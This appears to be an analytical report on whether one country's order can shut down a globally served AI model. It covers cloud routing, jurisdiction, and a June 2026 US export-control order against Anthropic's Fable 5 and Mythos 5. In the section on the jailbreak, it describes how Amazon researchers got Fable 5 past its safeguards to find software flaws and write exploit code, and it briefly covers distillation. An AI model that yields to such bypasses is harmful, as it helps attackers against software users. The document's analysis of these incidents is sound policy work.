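# How far one country's order to shut down a globally served AI model can reach

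## What does it mean to shut down a model that runs in many countries?

A withdrawal order is a binding government instruction to stop offering an AI model to some or all users. Companies develop the leading models in their home countries, run them on computers in several others and sell access almost everywhere, but a government's authority mostly stops at its own border. The reach of an order therefore limits how well it can protect against a dangerous model. A government may remove the model from its own territory and still face the harm it feared from people abroad who keep using it. Reach is both legal (what a state may lawfully command) and practical (which people and machines it can get hold of), and an order can have only one of these kinds of reach.

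### From a phone to the weights and back

Most of the strongest models are served, meaning that users reach them over the internet while the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. To see how many parties handle a single request, suppose an office worker in Lisbon types a question into an American developer's chatbot app.

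The phone is in Portugal and belongs to the worker or the employer. The developer writes the app and can close the account, and the company behind the app store, usually Apple or Google, can remove the app from its catalogue. The question then travels over the network of a Portuguese operator, which has to obey Portuguese orders. Many services next use a content delivery network, a firm that keeps machines close to users to speed up traffic. OpenAI's *Sub-processor List* (2025), a register of the outside firms that handle customers' data, lists Cloudflare in this role, with processing at whichever data centre is closest to the user, which could be in Portugal or another country. So a company with American headquarters is already handling the request in Europe before it reaches the model.

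The developer's software now checks the account and chooses where to send the request, and from this point it is hard to predict which country the request will be in. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, inference (running the trained model to produce an answer) may happen in any available geography by default. The only alternative is to keep it in the United States, for which customers of the newer models pay 1.1 times the standard rate. Anthropic's *Where are your servers located?* lists the US, Australia and select countries in Europe and Asia as possible destinations for commercial traffic, and adds that the company stores the data in the US. An earlier version of that page said that Anthropic trained and hosted on US servers only, so the foreign locations were added later.

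OpenAI's April 2025 list gave sixteen countries for Microsoft's cloud, from Norway to South Africa. Some of them may not have run the models, because storing a conversation and computing the answer are separate operations. OpenAI offers ChatGPT customers storage in ten regions but promises in-region computing in far fewer. A January 2026 update to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025) lists the United States and Europe, and tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reports that the United Arab Emirates has since been added. A country where conversations are stored may therefore have no machines that run the model.

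Who controls the copy of the weights that serves a customer depends on how the customer bought access. Anthropic distinguishes platforms that it manages itself from platforms that partners operate. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, operates one of the partner platforms, Bedrock, and sells models from many developers through it. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team owns one deployment account per model provider in each cloud region (a group of data centres in one area). The team makes a "deep copy" of the provider's software into that account and gives the provider no access to it. If the Lisbon employer buys through Bedrock, Amazon's staff therefore control the copy that answers its requests. The developer may have a contractual right to demand that copy's removal, but on this description it could not remove the copy alone.

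AWS also moves requests between regions. Any supported commercial region worldwide can process a request under global routing, at a price about 10 per cent lower than for routing within one geography, according to AWS's *Global cross-Region inference*. The log entries stay in the region where the request began, so an inspector there could find a record of a computation that took place elsewhere. The set of possible regions can also change as AWS adds more, according to its *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*. The answer returns to Lisbon through the same chain of companies a few seconds after the question left.

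### Five things "shut down" can mean

A government that orders such a system shut down might want any of five results.

A government might want the developer to stop serving one country, which would leave the servers running and the weights where they are. The developer needs a way to tell where users are and a rule for refusing some of them, and it probably has both already. Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location?* describes inferring a user's city or region from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Anthropic's commercial terms also restrict customers to supported countries and regions, so there is already a list from which a country could be removed. Partners that run their own copies of the model would have to make the same change.

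Shutting down a model for everyone is in one respect simpler than shutting it down in one country, because nobody has to work out where each user is. The developer withdraws the model from its own service, and each cloud partner switches off the copy it operates. The weights remain in storage, so the companies can restore the service about as quickly as they ended it.

Even after a worldwide withdrawal, the developer's employees may keep using the model, and outsiders would not be able to tell. A government that wants to stop internal use has to cover it in the order and then either inspect the company or trust it to comply. Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic is complying with a government order* that the US order to Anthropic of June 2026 covered foreign nationals on the developer's own staff. Internal use is important if the worry is that AI will speed up AI research. Barnett (2026) points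 out in *The Closing Window* that a model able to automate such research could drive rapid progress through inference alone, without any outside customers.

Stopping further training would prevent the next model, or the next version of this one, but would leave today's model answering questions. Training also requires large and conspicuous equipment. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (specialised chips), whereas only a few are needed for inference, which means running the trained model. He concludes that governments can restrain training much more easily than inference. That advantage would shrink if developers learned to spread a training run over many small sites. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) separate training and inference from post-training, the further tuning of an existing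 model, and observe that restricting training does little about dangerous systems that developers have already trained. Authorities must locate the hardware used for any of these activities before they can inspect it or turn it off.

The most drastic aim is to destroy every copy of the weights. This is difficult because developers ordinarily run many instances of the weights on different hardware during training and save numerous checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model. Serving the model abroad adds at least one copy per location. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, small enough to fit on a consumer drive. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Even with tamper-proof logs, someone might extract the weights through the physical behaviour of the chips, which would be far easier for the developer than for a burglar. Anyone may download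 the weights of an open-weight model, so strangers hold most of the copies from the start.

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and wants governments to keep the option of a halt, sets a demanding standard because he has in mind one state proving to a rival that no copy survives. A domestic regulator that can question engineers under oath, and fine the company heavily for lying, might reasonably settle for a sworn statement that the weights are gone, which would be useful evidence but not proof.

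Because these aims differ so much, the wording of an order matters. A developer could comply with an order to stop serving the public while its staff still used the model to help train a successor. Barnett and colleagues judge that shutting down an AI is technically fairly straightforward if it runs only in data centres, but difficult once it has spread to personal computers and similar devices. Even the data-centre case can still be hard for a government, because someone must have the authority and the ability to give the instruction at each data centre, and some of the data centres are abroad.

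### Making rules, judging cases and using force

Lawyers divide a state's authority, or jurisdiction, into three kinds. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to apply rules to people and conduct, including some abroad. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power of the state's courts to hear a case and bind the parties. The American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) defines jurisdiction to enforce as the ability to induce or compel compliance or to punish noncompliance. A parliament may forbid a foreign company to offer a model to its citizens, and a court may fine the company for breaking that law, but the state may have trouble collecting the fine if the company keeps its money elsewhere.

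International law allows states to make rules on fairly broad grounds. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential 1987 summary by a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars, lists the main ones. A state may make rules for conduct, persons and things on its territory, including servers in a data centre, whoever owns them. It may regulate its nationals' activities at home and abroad, so the developer's home country can claim authority over what the developer does worldwide. It may also regulate conduct elsewhere that has a substantial effect on its territory, and certain foreign conduct directed against its security.

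A country where people merely use the model has to rely mainly on effects. The security ground fits awkwardly, because a developer that sells subscriptions to the public is not directing anything against the state, even if one of its customers is. The 1987 text covers conduct that "has or is intended to have" a substantial effect, while the newer *Restatement (Fourth)*, which H2O's *Territorial Principle* reproduces in an open legal casebook, covers only conduct that "has" one. Read literally, the newer wording gives less support to a government that wants to act before a catastrophe. Such a government would do better to point to what the model is doing in the country now, through residents' ordinary use, than to what it might do next year. Both texts are American accounts of international law, and a foreign court need not follow them.

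The law is stricter about enforcement, and the classic authority is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927. On 2 August 1926, a French mail steamer, the *Lotus*, collided on the high seas with a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, which sank, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities asked its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence. They then arrested him and prosecuted him for manslaughter, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested that only its own courts could try a French officer for his conduct aboard a French ship. The two governments agreed to put the question to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

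France argued that Turkey had to show a rule permitting the prosecution. Turkey replied that it was free to prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The Court held that states have "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws to persons and acts outside their territory. It treated the Turkish ship as equivalent to Turkish territory and knew of no rule that prevented Turkey from acting on effects felt there. It reserved its opinion on whether a victim's nationality would be enough by itself, so a user country has a stronger claim when it complains of harm within its territory than when it complains of harm to its citizens abroad.

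The Court presumed the opposite about the use of power abroad. Unless a treaty or custom permits it, a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". Turkey could try Demons because he had stepped off the ship. The article of the Turkish penal code that France believed the prosecutors had used made arrest in Turkey a condition of punishing a foreigner for an offence abroad. If the *Lotus* had turned round and sailed for Marseille, Turkey would have had the same law but no defendant in court.

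The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea now reserves collision cases of this kind to the ship's flag state or the accused officer's own state, and many lawyers think the Court overstated states' freedom to make laws about conduct abroad. The judgment's bar on using power "in any form" in another state's territory has lasted much better. For AI, it means at least that one country's officials may not enter a data centre in another and shut down the machines. Whether they may disable the same machines remotely is more contested, although the words "in any form" weigh against it.

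### Three countries, one model

A simplified case helps distinguish these powers. A developer has its headquarters, managers, bank accounts and training cluster in country A. A cloud host runs copies of the model in A and B, through a local company in each. People in A, B and C use the model. C has customers and the networks that carry their traffic, but no servers running the model and no office or money belonging to the developer. A is therefore the home country, a server country and a user country, while B is a server country and a user country, and C is only a user country.

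| Country | Grounds for applying its rules | What it can physically seize | Whom it can compel on its own soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Territory, nationality, effects | Servers in A with their copies of the weights; the training cluster | The developer, its managers and its bank; the cloud host's company in A; networks and users in A |
| B | Territory, effects | Servers in B with their copies of the weights | The cloud host's company in B; networks and users in B |
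| C | Effects, perhaps protection of the state | No machine that runs the model; at most, users' devices | Networks and users in C, and any other go-between with a presence there |

A's officials may not enter the data centre in B, but they can stay in A and order the developer's managers to have the copies in B switched off. The managers must then act through whatever access or contract they have with the host, whose company in B also answers to B's government. B can seize the machines in its own data centres, but not those in A, which B's residents can reach over the internet. C can pass the same law and send the developer the same order.

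## What happened when the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a San Francisco company, to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models. Within five hours, the company had turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. The order stayed in force for eighteen days. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

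### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went to the general public. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected.

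Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes two earlier disputes. After the first, over military use of the company's models, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The second was over foreign access. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that were to receive Mythos. The administration approved the list, and the company then added about 50 more names. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency, which handles US signals intelligence, was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's launch.

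The immediate trigger came from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also runs its models. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to prompt Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

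Accounts of Friday 12 June differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to get the company to pull the model. A company source said the government called at 1pm Eastern Time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no further details. In both accounts, the government first wanted the models withdrawn from everyone, and Anthropic did not withdraw them.

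The Commerce Department then sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21pm according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to any user abroad, or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in the letter of criminal and civil penalties. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10pm, but Anthropic's other models kept running.

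Late that evening, Amazon's cloud business said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Through this request, the order reached the copies that Amazon operates in the United States and abroad, and no American official had to access a foreign machine.

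### Why a rule about foreigners also cut off Americans

The letter did not require a worldwide shutdown. Read literally, it allowed Anthropic to keep serving every American, and the department could have licensed other users too. But the company could limit service to Americans only if it knew immediately which users were American. Anthropic later said it switched off both models because the order took effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

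Location checks could not identify the users covered by the order, because an IP address does not show nationality. If Anthropic had blocked connections from outside the United States, a French engineer working in Boston would have kept her access, in breach of the order, while an American student in Paris would have lost his for no legal reason. Business accounts are harder to check, because the customer is a firm and the users are its employees. The firm would have to check its employees' nationalities and pass the results to Anthropic. In its briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed internal controls of this kind.

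Dean Ball, a former White House official, warned users to expect to have to prove their citizenship. But the export regulations do not count lawful residents of the United States as foreign persons, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. To admit everyone the rule allowed and nobody else, Anthropic would have had to check immigration papers as well as passports.

Caution was the obvious choice because serving the wrong person could lead to prosecution, whereas turning away an American would lose the company revenue and goodwill. With more notice, Anthropic might have built identity checks like those that banks use and complied with the same letter by serving only Americans. The worldwide effect therefore depended on what the company's software could do on one Friday evening. A government could not rely on such an order to stop a model worldwide if the developer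 already knew its users' nationality.

The claim that foreign users could not be separated from American ones comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted and had an interest in showing how disruptive it was. The claim is easy to believe for Fable 5, which Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It is less obviously true for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had chosen that model's few recipients by name. Even so, an American bank or software firm among them would have had foreign nationals on its security team, and someone would have had to identify them before the company could keep using the model.

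### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 in a way that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Little of this is disputed, but people disagree about how much it mattered.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's version on X that weekend. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the government reluctantly imposed the control. Senior officials told Politico the control was a last resort. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and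 Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

Anthropic maintained that the bypass was narrow. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company contrasted this with a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour and which no tester had yet found in Fable 5. When it later ran the same tasks on other models, three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that it tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. If those results are right, an attacker who lost Fable 5 that night could have done the same work with another model, and even a perfectly enforced worldwide order would have removed very little of this danger.

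Some outside evidence supports this. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. In *The Anthropic episode*, the legal scholar Christakis cites a New York Times report that some officials involved later thought the document was misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities that had alarmed them.

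The government's better defence is that it was judging the model as a whole. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation when members pressed him about the analysis. The letter came about a day after Jassy's call, so any thorough evaluation must have begun before the call, which is possible given the reported pressure from the National Security Agency. But Anthropic says that researchers from the same centre tested both its old and its new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

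The published evidence favors Anthropic's position on this jailbreak, although most of the tests are Anthropic's own. That evidence doesn't settle whether Fable 5 should have been on sale at all. Anthropic thought it likely that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, and an official who believed that had reason to worry about the next discovery even if this one was minor.

### What other governments could do

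A state can ban a service on its territory far more easily than it can make a foreign company provide one. Allied governments faced this limit over the following days. The United States had not consulted or notified them, and their reported responses were public statements, requests to the White House and plans for their own models.

On Sunday 14 June, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". Bertuzzi's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* adds that the Commission was studying the practical consequences for European users. The Commission then took the matter to the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) remarks that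 the decision was no longer Anthropic's, so the Commission had to negotiate with the US government, which could switch the model off.

It is not entirely clear how much European bodies lost. The Next Web describes Anthropic in one passage as still in talks to give Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but in another lists ENISA and NATO among existing users whom the order cut off. A wire report from the G7 summit, Michael West Media's *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI* (2026), describes the European Union as still seeking access to Mythos on 17 June, so ENISA more probably lost a promised tool than a working one. According to the same report, Anthropic had already given Mythos to selected organisations in more than fifteen countries, including health, power and water bodies that used it to scan their systems for weaknesses. This casts doubt on The Next Web's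 statement that ENISA's access would have been the first outside the United States and Britain.

Those organisations probably suffered the most serious loss. If Anthropic is right about Mythos's abilities, a water company halfway through a security scan with the model had no equivalent to fall back on. Users of Fable 5 probably lost less, because it had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models still worked. British politicians nonetheless spoke of hospitals and researchers suddenly losing Fable 5, and some press accounts described them as building it into their daily work.

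Keir Starmer's government lobbied the White House for an exemption over the first weekend, but a source close to President Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Later articles treat the phrase as the reply that Downing Street received, though it came from an unnamed person speaking to a newspaper. Britain did not get special treatment. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* also reported that officials expected any relaxation to apply globally, which is broadly what happened to Fable 5 two weeks later. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relays a report that the administration would make no exception for the G7 countries either.

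The G7 leaders were meeting that week in Évian-les-Bains, France. At the opening dinner on Monday 15 June, representatives of several members raised with Lutnick the idea of a "trusted partners" scheme, which would let allied countries or selected companies use the most advanced American models. The talks were exploratory and produced no agreement, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. The White House replied only that it had an open line of communication with its allies.

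Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they accepted their dependence and failed to diversify (Fortune, 2026). Diversifying is slow, however: the technological sovereignty package that the European Commission published on 3 June, nine days before the order, aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity over five to seven years, according to Nolan (2026) in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. France's Mistral, the EU's most credible developer, lagged behind the American companies. Europe could not have built a replacement for Mythos 5 in the eighteen days that the order lasted.

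### A return in stages

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday. Lutnick joined parts of the talks from France. By Tuesday the two sides had reached an impasse. Amodei met Trump at the summit, and the president later said he no longer regarded the company as a national security threat.

The Commerce Department first relaxed the order on Friday 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations "and their foreign national employees", or to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter and notes that it did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list held more than 100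 US companies and federal agencies. Anthropic no longer had to sort users at these organisations by nationality. It needed to know only which organisation a user worked for, which it already knew, so a French engineer at an approved American bank could use the model again.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Access over the whole period was as follows.

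| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June to the evening of 12 June | General public | A small group of chosen organisations |
| Evening of 12 June to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | Users worldwide on Anthropic's own services; cloud partners to follow | Approved US organisations, with Anthropic still discussing others with the government |

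One trade report contradicts this sequence, most likely by mistake. In *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, Thubron describes a lawsuit by Legion, a California company with developers in Canada, and mentions that Anthropic had already restored Fable 5 with nationality-based controls and extra screening. That would badly weaken the explanation for the worldwide shutdown, because Anthropic would have built within days the checks it said it lacked. But Legion sued on 23 June, and three days later, according to Axios, the restrictions on Fable 5 had not changed. The law firm Mayer Brown, in its 30 June briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), likewise found no exemption for Fable 5 in the second letter. According to Anthropic's own timeline, the model returned on 1 July, to users everywhere.

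Anthropic made concessions to get the restrictions lifted. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless programming work more often. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick's letter lifting the controls recorded Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

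Anthropic also offered the US government expanded early access to its most capable new models before release. British testers had helped test Fable 5 before its launch, but in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). The report does not link that decision to the June order, but it does show that a developer can treat a government that recently switched off its best product differently from one that could only ask for access to be restored.

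The order also influenced OpenAI, although it was not addressed to that company. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the process was not optimal. Kessler later told Congress that developers now knew the bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not join the voluntary testing scheme that Trump had created on 2 June. After Anthropic's experience, a government request put much of the same pressure on developers as an order. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and damaging to global safety and governance.

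### Was it a "kill switch"?

Before the first weekend was over, many Europeans were calling the cut-off a "kill switch". Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, called it a clear case of one, and said it refuted those who had claimed the United States would never order a general disruption of digital services against Europe. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that others could unplug a dependent nation overnight. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of a digital colony. On 15 June, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) declared that the kill switch was no longer hypothetical, and described the restrictions as a step towards making such cut-offs normal.

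The phrase combines a claim about power with a claim about purpose. The claim about power is correct. One government removed two leading models from every country in one evening by sending a letter to one company, and no ally could reverse it. Latombe's version goes too far, because the order covered only two of Anthropic's models and left its other services, and those of other developers, running. The French council wrote of restrictions on non-US users, and Bertuzzi reported that Anthropic had cut off all non-US users. Both statements follow the wording of the order, but in practice users in the United States lost Fable 5 that night too.

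Christakis, who teaches at the University of Grenoble Alpes, rejects the claim about the order's purpose. He argues that the administration wanted the models withdrawn from everyone and asked for that first. When Anthropic declined, officials needed a power they could use immediately, and he sees no obvious one that would have let them stop Americans from using an American model at home. Export controls were available, and by nature they distinguish between domestic and foreign persons. In the 1990s the United States used them in the same way to restrict exports of strong encryption while leaving Americans free to use it. On this view, the order separated nationals from foreigners because export controls do, though lawyers dispute whether they were the right legal tool. He adds that a measure that also cut off Americans would be a strange way to single out Europe.

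He does not defend dividing users by nationality, which was a poor guide to who might misuse the model. The order covered a French specialist protecting a hospital network but not an American criminal.

The loss of American access is the weakest part of Christakis's case, because the order did not require it. Americans lost access because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users, and officials who wanted to cut off only foreigners would have written much the same letter. The earlier demand for a complete withdrawal is much better evidence, because a government that wanted to keep Fable 5 for Americans is unlikely to have begun by asking Anthropic to withdraw it from them too. Sources on both sides describe that demand, and City AM also reported that the government originally intended to make Anthropic withdraw the models entirely while officials assessed them.

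The history of the Mythos list fits his account less well. Officials were uneasy about foreign recipients weeks before Amazon found anything, so the restriction on foreign nationals probably reflected a real worry as well as a legal need. But they were worried about leaks to China, and nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone in Washington wanted to weaken European hospitals or banks. The partial return on 26 June is harder to explain as an accident of legal drafting, because by then the department could choose whom to readmit, and it chose American organisations. For the next four days, more than 100 of them had Mythos 5 while the allied bodies that had used it before the order were still waiting.

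## Can the developer's home country lawfully cut off users abroad?

A developer's home country has more power over it than any other government, but American law gave only doubtful support to the June 2026 order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users. Export controls fit some ways of sending a model abroad quite well, but they fit poorly in the most common case, where someone in another country types a question and reads the answer. No court has decided whether export controls cover that case.

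The home country has the company's managers and money within reach, and it can threaten the managers with prison. In the United States, section 1760 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets a maximum of twenty years in prison for an individual who wilfully breaks the export rules. An executive could defy a foreign regulator and stay out of that country, but would have to leave the United States to avoid prosecution for defying the Commerce Department.

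American officials still need a statute, because an agency has only the powers that Congress has given it. A company harmed by an order may ask a court to strike it down for exceeding those powers. Christakis notes that no agency has powers over AI software like those the Food and Drug Administration has to approve products before sale or have them recalled. The officials who wanted Fable 5 withdrawn therefore had to use a law that Congress had written for other purposes.

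### From the statute to the letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which are based on the Export Control Reform Act and govern exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's letter to Anthropic, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of the Act and allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, section 744.22 of the regulations, lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, will get them.

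The bureau does this by sending an "is informed" letter, so called because the company needs a licence from the moment the bureau informs it. The bureau gives no public notice and no period for comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers with suspected links to weapons of mass destruction. Public rules often follow these private letters. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world.

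That breadth is hard to reconcile with section 744.22, because the letter covers Canadian programmers as well as Chinese intelligence officers and does not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models would serve. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported ability to carry out cyberattacks gave the bureau a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but know of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on this ground. The department could reply that the section is about the risk of diversion, and that an intelligence officer can easily open an account in Lisbon under a false name. This is a fair point about online services, but it would also justify worldwide control of almost any useful program that a company sells over the internet.

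Section 4817 is the better legal basis for a worldwide rule because it does not depend on military intelligence, but it is hard to decide which models are essential to national security. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests a government might apply. The first is whether a model adds materially to what an adversary can already get elsewhere. Under that test, Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do the same work counts heavily against the order. The second is only whether the model has a sensitive capability, and nearly every leading model does. Hoefer thinks the second test is stronger than its critics admit, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. It is also easier to apply, since officials need not track every rival model. The department has not published a standard of either kind.

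Both provisions control exports, so the department also had to show that Anthropic was exporting something. The letter covered sending or taking the models out of the United States and their "release" to a foreign national. The second part relies on the deemed-export rule, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. If an engineer in San Francisco gives a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague in the same office, the law treats it as an export to India. The rule applies only if there is a release. When the bureau revised its rules in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology.

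### Weights, answers and access

There are three things that Anthropic might have been exporting: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) calls model weights the cleanest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself and sending them to someone abroad is much like sending any other controlled file. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put certain weights on the control list in January 2025. In May 2025 the bureau began to rescind that rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The department therefore had no working rule on weights to apply to Anthropic in 2026, and had to impose a control by letter.

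A control on weights would have little effect on ordinary users, who never receive them. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, expects it to affect mainly the developer's foreign employees, possibly including researchers who could have fixed the problem that worried the government. It would also affect where the developer can put its servers. If Anthropic copies its weights to a data centre in Australia, they cross a border even though Anthropic controls them at both ends. The US government could refuse a licence for that copy, but Australians could still use the model on machines in Virginia.

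The model's answers are a more promising basis for cutting off users abroad. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use other controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 writes working attack code for a customer in Brazil, the answer may be controlled technology, and the customer has received it. Harvard Law Review concedes that this theory, which it credits to Rozenshtein, avoids the problem of release.

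But most answers contain nothing of the kind. The government would have to name the controlled item that an answer helps someone build, and the letter named none. Mayer Brown also points out that the regulations cover information "required" for such an item, while the statute uses the word "necessary". Harvard Law Review adds that an answer nobody has yet requested is at most potential access. This theory would more naturally support an order that barred Anthropic from giving foreigners attack code but let it help them with harmless tasks such as tax returns. Rozenshtein recognises this, and thinks a ban on all foreign use requires the further claim that the model's safeguards are too weak to hold back the dangerous answers. The ban's legality would then depend largely on how serious Amazon's jailbreak was, and the published evidence on that favours Anthropic.

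The department chose to control access. Its letter applied the licence requirement to the two models by name, without singling out weights or particular answers, and treated a foreign person's use of them as needing permission. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but the firm traces the word back to at least 1996, when the drafters did not have chatbots in mind.

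The best argument for treating access as a transfer rests on distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, extract its models' abilities this way. The department might argue that if people abroad can obtain a model's abilities by asking enough questions, letting foreigners ask questions amounts to releasing the technology.

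Harvard Law Review answers this by comparing chats to object code, the form of a program that computers run and people mostly cannot read. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the human-readable source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If that possibility does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every chat one. This reply is strong for a foreign national living in Boston but weaker for a user in Paris, because the exclusion belongs to the deemed-export rule, and sending object code out of the country is still exporting software. For the Paris user, the better reply is that Anthropic sends only answers and keeps the program. Distillation also takes a great many questions, so it supports limits on heavy or suspicious use much better than a ban on asking even one.

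### What the department had told cloud companies

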